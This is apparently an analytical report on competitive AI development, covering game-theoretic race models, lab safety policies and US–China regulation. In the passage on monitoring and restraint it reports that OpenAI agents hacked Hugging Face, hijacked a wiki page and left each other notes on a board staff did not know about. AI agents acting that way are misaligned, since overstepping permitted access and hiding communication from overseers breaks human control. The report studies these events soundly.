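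Cutting corners on safety improves a state's chance of winning less when luck matters more, so less decisive races are usually safer. In the main example, where enmity is 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when *m* is above about 6. Below that, openness reduces the risk because a state that is far behind learns that it is and stops cutting corners. One of the paper's historical examples is the missile race of the late 1950s. The US Air Force thought the Soviet Union had hundreds of intercontinental missiles, so the United States hurried to build its own. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had four.

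They expect a race to become more decisive as the technology matures and developers learn which methods work. Openness would then help early in a race and become dangerous near the end. It is hard to say how decisive the frontier AI race is. Developers know that more compute and better training produce stronger models, which suggests it is highly decisive, but first place has changed hands several times in 2026.

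### When the follower gambles

In the original model, a longer lead always makes the leader more careful. That stops being true if the follower can deploy a crude version of the technology and might win with it. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models two states that learn about a dangerous technology over time. A state that has fully mastered the technology can use it safely. Before then, it can wait, or deploy early and risk a disaster that hurts both states.

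A state with more knowledge can choose an AI system weaker than its best, which it understands well and can run at lower risk. A state that is behind has only one crude system that is dangerous to use. If it catches up, it can get the same performance more safely, so a close race can be safer than one with a clear leader.

Whether a gap is safer than a tie depends on the follower's enmity multiplied by the chance that its crude version would settle the race. If that product is high, the follower deploys early, and the gap is more dangerous than a tie. If it is moderate, the follower waits until it has caught up, and the tie is more dangerous. If it is very low, nobody deploys early. The proof covers only certain ranges of risk and speed of learning, but the pattern also appeared in numerical tests over a wider range.

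This is a serious problem for the argument that a longer American lead brings safety. Chinese labs are a few months behind and clearly capable. If Beijing also came to believe that losing would be nearly as bad as a catastrophe, a moderate American lead could make China more reckless, though a very large one might make it give up. Stafford and colleagues warn against using their results to justify widening or narrowing gaps between great powers, because reducing enmity may work better and, in their model, never increases the risk.

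They also find that safer technology can lead to more disasters. In an example with enmity of 0.3, states don't use their most powerful version if each attempt has more than about a 20% chance of disaster. Below about 17%, they use it at every stage of the race. Research that cut the risk per attempt from 21% to 16% would therefore make a disaster more likely overall. Further advances would eventually reduce the total risk, because states already using their most powerful version at every stage could not respond by taking more risk.

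An alignment advance that reassures governments without making AI safe could have the same effect. This complicates the proposal by Rendall and colleagues that Washington share solutions to the alignment problem. Sharing would be most useful if China were going to deploy its strongest systems anyway. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) presents a related model of a pact in which the leader shares other discoveries in return for the follower's restraint.

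### Slowing down without an agreement

In September 2026 Amodei called for "pacing the frontier", which means slowing AI development so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, ask when two selfish companies would slow down without a government forcing them to. They think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

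Each firm can set its speed anywhere from a complete pause to full speed, and can change it at any time. Safety knowledge improves steadily at a fraction *g* of full speed. Once the more capable firm exceeds what safety researchers can handle, but not before, a disaster that would end both firms' profits could happen at any time. A firm's profits grow at rate *α* as its own capability rises and shrink at rate *β* as its rival's does.

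The outcome depends on how the risk of disaster per unit of time compares with two thresholds:

- Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the firms race. Either would gain by breaking away from a shared slow pace, even if its rival then raced too.
- Between the thresholds, both racing and pacing are stable. Each firm will go slowly if it expects the other to, and will race if it expects a race.
- Above (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing is stable and an all-out race is not. A firm would rather slow down for a while even if its rival never did.

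If *α* is 2, *β* is 1 and safety knowledge improves at half of full speed, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1. If safety knowledge improves at 90% of full speed, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2. With a constant risk of 0.3, the firms would race in the first case and could keep to a safe pace in the second. Faster safety research makes pacing easier because firms give up less by waiting for it.

These thresholds help clarify the earlier dispute over whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma. When the danger is low, racing prevails, as supporters of racing say. When it is moderate, the outcome depends on what each country expects the other to do, as Katzke and Futerman say. The two camps may disagree about the game because they disagree about how dangerous AI is. If Washington and Beijing also disagree about the danger, one might see a reason for restraint that the other does not.

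The model also implies that companies are most likely to race when the danger is real but modest. Because the firms in the model care only about their own profits, a risk too small to make them slow down could still be far too large for everyone else.

Secrecy makes pacing harder. If rivals see a firm's progress only when it deploys a model, the firm can speed up during the delay before anyone notices. With Claude Mythos Preview, that delay was about three and a half months. If safety knowledge improved at half of full speed, a firm that cheated for that long would gain a lead of about seven weeks of full-speed work. When the danger is moderate, pacing works only if the delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh therefore suggest putting independent evaluators such as METR inside companies to track unreleased models.

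This result differs from the 2013 model's finding that ignorance is safest because the teams in that model choose their safety level once and cannot respond to each other. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that sees a rival speed up can speed up too, and fear of that response keeps both firms slow. Information about a rival is much more useful to competitors trying to restrain each other than to those who have already decided to race.

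### Several labs and one prize

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. If the same total resources are split among more firms, the industry puts more of them into speed, and AGI is more likely to end in disaster when it arrives. When the number of firms passes a certain threshold, they race even though each expects building AGI to do it more harm than good.

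Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it can make AGI more or less dangerous, depending on whether the number of firms is above or below that cutoff. Limiting a lab's chips will slow it down, but the lab might also put fewer resources into safety, so chip controls do not automatically reduce risk.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how racing affects the risk of catastrophe and the length of a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. In the paper's model, three American labs choose how much of their compute to spend on making their AI more capable during this period. The period lasts 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe, if the labs race, and 69 months, with a 6% chance, if they follow a common rule that maximises their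 joint payoff.

A racing lab moves faster than the common rule for two reasons. It competes for commercial leadership, which it is more likely to win if it arrives early. It also counts only a third of the danger it creates, because it ignores the value a catastrophe would destroy at the other two labs. Gan calls this second reason the hazard externality.

A lab compares the reduction in risk from waiting another month with what the month costs it. A racing lab slows down only if the month reduces hazard by at least:

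*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

Here *N* is the number of labs, *r* is the monthly discount rate, *κ* is how much a head start improves a lab's chance of winning, and *π* is the prize's share of the industry's value. With three labs, *r* = 0.25%, *κ* = 7.5% and *π* = 0.5, a racing lab would accept a month's delay only if it reduced hazard by at least 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3%. Under a common rule, the labs would accept any month of delay that reduced hazard by at least 0.25%. Racing labs therefore turn down many delays that would benefit all of them.

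Gan then removes each force separately. The chance of catastrophe changes like this:

| | Labs compete for the prize | Arriving early does not help win the prize |
|---|---|---|
| Each lab counts a third of the danger it creates | 75% | 12% |
| Each lab counts all of it | 33% | 6% |

The share of the problem due to the contest for the prize depends on whether the contest or the externality is removed first. Removing the contest first closes 63 of the 69 points between racing and the common rule, or 91%. If each lab already counts all the danger it creates, removing the contest closes only the remaining 27 points, or 39%. The average of the two shares is 65%, but it falls to 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%. The split matters because sharing the prize would weaken the contest, while making labs pay for the risk they impose on others would reduce the externality.

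These figures describe a scenario and are not forecasts. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing labs put half their compute into capability research, and sets the strength of the contest to produce that split. The common rule is extreme, since it leaves only 0.06% of compute for capability research. If the rule could delay AI by at most a year, takeoff would last 30 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 47%.

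The comparisons between policies are more useful than the totals. If one of the three labs adopts the common rule alone, its rivals cut their research share from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls only to 57%. The risk is 53% with two racing labs and 81% with four or five. Gan gives each lab its own compute and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues split a fixed total, but both find that more labs mean more risk. These results make the breadth of China's AI industry, which Gul considers a strength, look like a weakness.

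Gan also finds that open source could remove the incentive to race. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, each lab's work would speed up everyone equally, so nobody could get ahead. The labs would then slow to the common pace. Chinese open-weight releases fall well short of this, and American labs publish even less. The Chinese releases come after a delay, and a lab can publish a model's weights without revealing everything it learned while building it.

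A tie is thus the most dangerous situation in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where a team can break it by cutting corners, and the safest in Gan's ideal version of open source, where cutting corners cannot break it.

### What changes when the assumptions do

All these models simplify, and some of their conclusions depend on the simplifications. The original formula, which is the easiest to test, predicts that two tied labs will take no precautions. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied in November 2026, yet Anthropic and OpenAI both test their models and add safeguards. Companies must have reasons for caution that the formula leaves out, such as customers, laws, reputation and their own employees. The formula may still be right that a closer race makes them less cautious.

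Armstrong and colleagues assume a single winner, but competition between real AI companies has no definite end, and a company in second place can make a lot of money. Racing still occurs in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where both firms go on earning profits, and in Gan's model, where every lab that survives keeps some value. A smaller prize makes the racing less severe. In Gan's model, reducing the prize from 50% to 25% of the industry's value lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 49%. The conclusion that competitors are more careful when less depends on winning therefore holds without a single winner.

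The benefit of a long lead is less certain because the loser can also cause a disaster. Suppose a leader's system has a 90% chance of working safely and a rival's system, four months later, has a 50% chance. If the two risks are independent, the chance that both work safely is 45%. The leader's care protects the world only until the rival's system arrives, unless the leader uses those months to build defences or stop the rival. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that both sides also become less careful when the loser's safety matters, since each benefits less from its own precautions.

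Most of the models also assume that safety work only hurts a developer's chances of winning, but some of it makes a product more reliable, and customers will pay for that. To include this in the original model, suppose complete safety lowers a developer's score by *k* units instead of one. The rival must then reduce its safety by *D*/*k* to overtake the leader, and the leader's safety becomes the smaller of 1 and *D*/(*ke*). With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, halving *k* from 1 to 0.5 raises the leader's safety from 0.2 to 0.4, just as doubling the lead would. If safety doesn't lower the score at all, the leader can be completely safe in any race.

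Making safety easier to achieve is attractive because neither country has to get ahead of the other or trust it. But it is not a complete answer, because states can respond by becoming more reckless, as in an example from Stafford and colleagues. In Gan's model, labs also race faster when safety research becomes more productive, but this cancels only 26% to 34% of the benefit. Requiring labs to spend 25% of their compute on safety instead of 5% lowers the modeled risk from 75% to 54%. Gan expects the voluntary accord that six American companies signed at the White House in September 2026 to reduce risk without slowing the race, because it covers safety audits but not speed.

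Another assumption is that a disaster ends the game for everyone. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same payoff of zero after a disaster. A real accident might hurt mainly the country that caused it. Stafford and colleagues modeled that case and got the same main results. A follower with enough to gain still gambles, and partial safety improvements can still backfire.

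Governments may also differ in how much they fear a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that if one state fears it less, that state cuts corners on safety and its more careful rival then does the same. They suggest, by analogy with research on wartime casualties, that autocracies may be less careful, but they offer no evidence about AI.

Survivable accidents could change the results more. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, fear of losing everything keeps the firms from racing, so a disaster that cost them only part of their profits would be a weaker deterrent. But a serious accident could also persuade both governments that the danger is real before anything worse happens. The models that end with the first disaster leave out this kind of learning, so they could be too pessimistic about long races that begin with small failures.

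Finally, several models treat each country as one player, which leaves out the rivalry among its companies. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper, has two main actors, the United States and China, and finds that they end up sabotaging each other although cooperation would bring the most growth. Tan, in *The Suicide Region*, also models a race between the two countries.

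Because of that rivalry, *D* is zero for both Anthropic and OpenAI if they are tied, even if China is three months behind. The original formula therefore supports Amodei's call for legislation that binds all the American companies at once.

Gan leaves out foreign labs, which a domestic rule would not bind. The common rule would make takeoff 51 months longer. If it applied only to American labs, Chinese labs, which are only about three months behind, would have ample time to overtake them, and the danger would come from a race outside the rule. American companies could use a three-month lead for a short delay, but a delay as long as Gan's would have to bind Chinese labs too.

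## Whether competition has lowered safety in practice

Most of the formal models predict that developers take more risks in at least some close races. That prediction is hard to test because AI companies disclose little about how they make safety decisions. The evidence so far consists of an experiment on volunteers, the companies' published policies, and scattered reports of what the companies have done.

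### A race between volunteers

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 338 people online and matched them in pairs. Each player ran an imaginary company racing the other player's company to develop a technology. In every round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and had a higher immediate payoff. Games lasted nine rounds on average, but the players did not know when theirs would end. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, and players who tied split the prize.

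However, a player who won or tied could lose everything. The chance of this was the proportion of rounds in which that player had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In a nine-round game, two players who always played safe would finish with 59 points each. Two who always played unsafe would average about 61 points each in the 10% group, 27 in the 60% group and 7 in the 90% group. Even in the 90% group, people often played unsafe.

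The researchers had registered two main predictions before collecting the data, and both failed. Players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and a separate test of their willingness to gamble did not predict how they played.

If a player had just played safe and the two were level, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high when the opponent had just played unsafe (coefficient 0.607; e^0.607 ≈ 1.8). When both had just played safe, each step of lead reduced the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. This second result is fragile, because it barely reached statistical significance and lost it when the researchers left out players' first-round choices. The estimates also imply that when a player had just played unsafe against a safe opponent, each extra step of lead slightly raised the odds of another unsafe choice.

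These patterns are weaker evidence than a successful prediction would have been, because searching data afterwards is more likely to turn up chance results. Every player also had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how people would have behaved without competition. A reckless player could lose only their own points, whereas an AI disaster could hurt everyone. The players were also individuals in a short game, while companies and governments have lawyers, customers and voters to answer to. The experiment is most useful as a reason to examine whether real companies copy each other's risks.

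### Policies that depend on competitors

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each publish a framework that lists dangerous capabilities and the safeguards each one requires. All three now take competitors' actions into account.

OpenAI added its clause in April 2025. OpenAI wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment, check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause as soon as it appeared. OpenAI does not seem to have announced any such adjustment, so it may never have used the clause.

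Google considers other companies' models when it decides whether its own is safe enough to release. According to its *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026), the extra risk from releasing a Google model is "likely low" if similarly capable public models have few safeguards. Google may also consider its protection against theft adequate if it matches that of similar models. However, the April version made the framework stricter in one respect by adding lower capability thresholds, so that Google would deal with some risks earlier.

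Google's reasoning is sound for a single release, but it could lower safeguards step by step if every company compared itself with the least careful one. Chinese open-weight models with weak safeguards, such as Kimi K3, make this more likely. Once such a model matches an older American one, the American company can reasonably argue that its safeguards no longer keep that capability from anybody. That argument doesn't apply to its newest models, because Chinese models take about four months to match them at hacking.

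Anthropic's policy has changed the most. The May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its requirements if a less careful developer reached the same capabilities first. Semafor reported that Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and dropped its pledge to pause. One executive told *Time* that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

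The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. But it also says this situation "has not yet arisen". Anthropic therefore weakened its promise because of pressure it expected, before any competitor had forced the choice.

What remains is a set of commitments that depend on competitors:

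- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will stop delaying if it no longer thinks it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument too, it will match or exceed their precautions, and delay if it has to.
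- If a competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

Anthropic's promises to delay apply only to models that could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost, or double the pace of AI progress. If it faces a close competitor with weak precautions, which is how many Americans see Chinese labs, Anthropic says only that it would strongly consider pausing. Its promise to delay while it has a lead turns Amodei's argument into company policy. But that promise doesn't hold if an American competitor is close, so with OpenAI roughly level, it would not apply today even if China were years behind.

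Anthropic also lists precautions that it thinks the whole industry needs but will not promise to take alone. For models that could replace the rare specialists needed to design new biological weapons, it recommends security that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to defeat. It promises that its own protections will be at least as strong as its existing ones and will cover more kinds of use. This difference is the clearest written evidence that competition reduces what a company will promise.

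Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments. In its defence, the company must now publish regular reports on the risks of its models, and it aims to have outside experts review them. These reports help outsiders judge risky decisions, but they do not prevent the company from making such decisions.

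### Testing time, money and staff

A change in policy matters less than a change in behaviour, and the public data on behaviour are poor.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving testers days where they had once had months, and The Decoder mentioned reports that the company had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. OpenAI was also automating more of its tests, so shorter reviews were not necessarily worse. No company regularly publishes how long its testers had with the final version of each model.

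Longer intervals between evaluations can improve testing. In October 2024 Anthropic extended the maximum time between rounds of evaluations from three months to six, because the shorter deadline encouraged rushed work. Anyone measuring safety by the number of tests per year would have counted this as a decline.

The resources companies give to safety are just as hard to track. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to a new team working on how to control superintelligence. Former staff later told reporters that the team never received that much. In September 2026 Anthropic published figures on how it divides its computing power, but they cover one company on one date, so they cannot show whether safety gets a smaller share when competition increases.

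OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute used to run the models being monitored. Before its agents hacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI had closely monitored only the work it considered riskiest. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the agents had been leaving each other notes for months on a message board that OpenAI's employees did not know about. A company short of compute has an obvious reason to avoid a 20% increase, but nobody has shown that OpenAI monitored so little because of competition rather than a mistake about which work was risky.

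Staff who resign can describe decisions that outsiders never see. Benton blamed competition for low safety spending when he left Anthropic, and Coxon warned about the race. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported that researchers and employees with direct knowledge of unreleased models feared executives would choose profits over safety. This testimony is serious, but worried employees are more likely than others to speak to reporters. No company publishes how many safety researchers join and leave each year, or why, so outsiders can't tell from a few prominent resignations whether safety teams are shrinking or growing.

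### China as an argument against regulation

American politicians often cite China when they oppose AI rules. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Senator Ted Cruz and other supporters argued that the United States would lose its lead over China if it regulated AI heavily. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. That November, President Trump wrote that without a single federal standard, China would "easily catch" the United States. In December he signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

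Opposition to AI rules did not closely track the narrowing of the American lead, as it should have if fear of a close Chinese rival were the main motive. Trump revoked the Biden administration's AI order on January 20, 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1 and a week before the stock market reacted. Opponents of California's safety bill had already cited China in 2024, when the American lead was at its longest. Many of those who cited China would probably have opposed the rules anyway, because of their cost or because they distrust regulation.

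Washington did not abandon safety measures after Moonshot's Kimi K3 narrowed the American lead in July 2026. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen its law by requiring companies to monitor frontier models during training. In September, six American companies signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House. Both were more likely responses to the Hugging Face hack than to anything Moonshot did.

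The China argument may still have delayed a federal law. It is hard to know, because Congress passes few technology laws even when no foreign rival is involved.

### Restraint despite competition

Anthropic gave the best-known example of restraint in April 2026, when it limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations about six weeks after dropping its pledge to pause. A company can therefore weaken its written promises and still behave cautiously, although outsiders then have less to hold it to the next time. Limiting access also had a commercial advantage, because a model that few people can use is harder for rivals to distil.

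OpenAI went further by slowing training as well as release. After the Hugging Face hack, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold on August 18. Forlini reports that OpenAI had never paused development over safety before. The company had also found early signs that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development at that level, even for models the company doesn't plan to release. So a voluntary rule and a public embarrassment together slowed a leading company in a close race.

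The pause was narrow, though, because smaller training runs and product work continued. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company says that the pause set it back against competitors and that a lab holding back alone can lose ground. The setback cannot have been very large, because GPT-6.2 Astra was roughly tied for first place three months later.

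In November, more than two dozen people told Mills about debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI over whether their strongest unreleased models were safe to release. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security.

Holding back a model does not slow the race to build the next one, because the company can still use the unreleased model for research. Fortune (2026) reported that by mid-August OpenAI's researchers were using 3.1 days of AI agent work for every day of human work. Unreleased models can also do damage, as they did when they carried out the Hugging Face hack. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

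Both companies have also let outside evaluators work inside them. METR assessed Anthropic's research in October, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November that METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would examine its models and safeguards. These evaluators could catch problems that a company does not make public. Fortune reported, for example, that OpenAI had failed to disclose an incident in which another group of its agents took over a German wiki page.

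Competition limits what these evaluators can tell the public. Anthropic heavily redacted METR's report and said it was withholding information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and say that Anthropic had made redactions, but this is direct evidence that competition makes safety work harder to check.

Companies sometimes copy each other's good behaviour as well. After OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss in November, Kaplan published Anthropic's, writing that he was "responding in kind". The volunteers in the experiment were also more likely to switch to safe play after their opponent had played safe.

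### What companies did with earlier leads

Amodei's case for staying ahead depends on companies using some of their lead for safety. The few available examples conflict on whether companies do this.

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and spent about six months making it safer before releasing it in March 2023. No competitor had a comparable public model, so the company could wait. By the spring of 2024, Google and Anthropic had caught up, while the American lead over China, as measured by Epoch AI, peaked in May. That month, OpenAI disbanded the safety team it had promised a fifth of its computing power. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". A lead of more than a year over China did not protect this work once OpenAI had close American competitors.

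Mythos Preview supports Amodei's argument better. Anthropic kept it restricted for nine weeks, about a third of the time Chinese labs apparently took to match it, even though OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which had a similar overall score, later in April. But Anthropic kept developing other models during those weeks, so it delayed selling a model rather than undertaking the six-month safety effort Amodei had described.

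These cases suggest that American companies put more pressure on each other than Chinese companies put on them. Most of the evidence that competition has weakened safety would look much the same if there were no Chinese labs. Anthropic's change of policy fits this pattern, because the competitors "blazing ahead" were probably American. In early 2026 the best Chinese models were several months behind, while OpenAI and Google were much closer. Chinese competition could matter more as the lag shrinks, particularly for companies that lose customers to cheaper open-weight models.

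### Data that could settle the question

Surprise releases offer a way to study how competition affects safety. DeepSeek's R1 and Kimi K3 both caught many Americans off guard. If Chinese competition lowers safety, American companies should have spent less time testing their next models after each of these releases. If competition among American companies matters more, testing time should have fallen further after an unexpected release by an American rival. The comparison would have to account for models becoming more dangerous, which gives companies a reason to test for longer.

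For this, researchers would need records that companies already have:

- the number of days between the end of each model's training and its release, and how long internal and outside testers had with the final version
- the share of compute and staff devoted to safety every quarter, using the same definition at each company
- the number of safety researchers who joined and left, with the reasons that leavers gave
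- every decision to shorten a test, relax a safeguard or bring forward a release, and whether the people making it mentioned a competitor

METR and the other evaluators inside the companies could collect these records in confidence and publish only averages, which would reveal little that could help a rival. Researchers would also need records from Chinese companies, because Moonshot and DeepSeek have been behind for years, and in the experiment the players who were behind were the most likely to take risks.

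## Safety rules and practice in China and the United States compared

Who leads in AI matters more if one country's companies are more careful than the other's. China has more binding national rules on generative AI than the United States, although many Americans assume that Chinese companies are reckless. Most of those rules control what a chatbot may say and do little to stop it from helping somebody attack a power grid or make a biological weapon.

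### Chinese rules

China's main rules for generative AI are the interim measures of August 2023, which cover services offered to the public on the mainland. A provider whose service could sway public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. The measures require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and ban content that incites people to overthrow the state, promotes terrorism or spreads harmful falsehoods.

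A Chinese technical standard from 2024 lists 31 risks that a provider should check, using a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. At least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it is supposed to refuse, and no more than 5% of a set it is supposed to answer. That second set includes questions about China's political system and history, so a company can't pass by making its chatbot avoid these subjects. The 31 risks include political content, discrimination, unfair business practices and unreliable answers, but not loss of human control or help with biological weapons.

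Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated content, often with a visible mark and always with a hidden one in the file's metadata. The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits the state to improving AI ethics rules, risk monitoring and safety supervision. It gives regulators a basis for stricter rules but doesn't itself require developers to test models for dangerous capabilities.

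These priorities reflect what Beijing fears most. The Straits Times opinion column *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) argues that Chinese leaders worry less about rogue AI than about people using AI to tear society apart.

Chinese officials and researchers write about catastrophic risk, but mostly in nonbinding documents. In September 2025, China's cybersecurity standards committee published version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which discusses nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and the possibility of people losing control of advanced systems. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, signed industry commitments to set up safety teams and test their models.

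In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, published the closest Chinese equivalent to the American companies' safety frameworks. Their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework sets "yellow lines" and "red lines" for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. It calls for developers to add safeguards if their model crosses a yellow line and to stop if it crosses a red line. But neither organisation makes one of China's leading commercial models.

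Binding rules may be moving in the same direction. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (Baptista, 2026) reports that China's draft export controls would ban exports of AI technology that generates or mutates malware and restrict tools that find software flaws. But the draft regulates exports, so a company could still build such tools for use inside China.

### American rules

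Congress has passed no comprehensive AI safety law, so the main American rules come from two states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, directly addresses catastrophic risk, the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical incidents (usually within 15 days) and protect whistleblowers. Companies can be fined up to $1 million per violation.

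California can punish a company for breaking its own framework but not for writing a weak one, because SB 53 lets each company decide how much risk is acceptable.

The compute threshold is also starting to look too high. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, so some of the law's duties for each new frontier model may not apply to them. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max was trained with about 15% of the threshold compute, by the estimate Luong cites. As algorithms improve, the law could miss many of the dangerous models it is aimed at.

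New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 1, 2027, and give companies 72 hours to report an incident. At the federal level, CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements and cannot block a release.

The federal government has other powers over models. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 within days of its release in June, citing national security, and later restricted OpenAI's Sol model. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that the government also told Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Mythos. These orders used export-control law, which governs who may have a technology but doesn't require developers to test anything.

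Members of Congress have proposed three stronger measures, none of which has become law: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the draft SAFE AI Act. According to Transformer's comparison in early December, each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and would leave stricter state laws in place. The MONITOR Act would also require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable for harm to third parties from their models' unintended actions.

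| | Binding? | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| China: generative AI measures, 2023 | Yes | Content |
| China: labelling rules, 2025 | Yes | Content |
| China: amended Cybersecurity Law, 2026 | Yes, but general on AI | Security and state supervision |
| China: AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, 2025 | No | Both content and catastrophe |
| China: industry commitments, 2024 | No | General safety practice |
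| China: Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, 2025 | No | Catastrophe |
| US: California's SB 53, 2026 | Yes | Catastrophe |
| US: New York's RAISE Act, 2027 | Yes, from January | Catastrophe |
| US: CAISI testing | No | Catastrophe and national security |
| US: company frameworks | Partly, through SB 53 | Catastrophe |

China therefore requires approval for things that American companies may release freely, while California requires disclosures about catastrophic risk that no Chinese law demands.

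### How the companies score

The Future of Life Institute's index is the broadest comparison of company practice. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence from before June 3, 2026. The highest possible score is 4.3.

| Company | Overall | Current harms | Risk assessment | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (US) | C+ (2.66) | B- | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI (US) | C (2.28) | C | C+ | D+ |
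| Google DeepMind (US-owned) | C (2.01) | C | C+ | D |
| Meta (US) | D+ (1.32) | D- | D+ | F |
| Z.ai (China) | D- (0.88) | C- | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud (China) | D- (0.87) | C- | F | F |
| xAI (US) | F (0.65) | F | D- | F |
| DeepSeek (China) | F (0.47) | D- | F | F |
| Mistral (France) | F (0.33) | F | F | F |

The American companies do better as a group, averaging 1.78 to the Chinese companies' 0.74. But the gap between Anthropic and xAI is about twice as large as the gap between the two countries' averages, so an American lead would mean something quite different for safety if xAI held it rather than Anthropic.

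The grades also track what the law requires. Z.ai and Alibaba score higher than Meta and xAI on current harms, a category that includes many of the problems Chinese regulators police. All three Chinese companies fail on risk assessment, which includes testing for dangerous capabilities. The Future of Life Institute found that none of them had published a full safety framework, and its reviewers called Z.ai's reliance on government guidance "complete passivity". Z.ai had signed the international Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in 2024, which included a promise to publish a framework.

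The institute isn't a neutral judge, because it campaigns for tighter limits on AI. Companies can earn credit in the index for endorsing the October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised, or for answering the index's survey. Z.ai answered the survey, but Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral did not. Only one of the seven reviewers works in China. The most serious gap is that the index leaves out Moonshot, which makes the strongest Chinese models.

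A low grade may also mean only that a company publishes little. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the American research firm SemiAnalysis looked at 857 models from nine Chinese companies and could match published safety results to only 31. Only nine had a result by launch day. The companies may have run private tests, and a list that long must include many minor versions that nobody would test separately. The 3.6% could support a comparison with American companies only if SemiAnalysis counted their releases in the same way.

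China has a growing number of safety researchers. Concordia AI counted 57 Chinese papers on frontier AI safety in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). But most of the research groups are at universities, so the papers provide little evidence of how carefully Moonshot or DeepSeek tests its models.

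### Testing the safeguards

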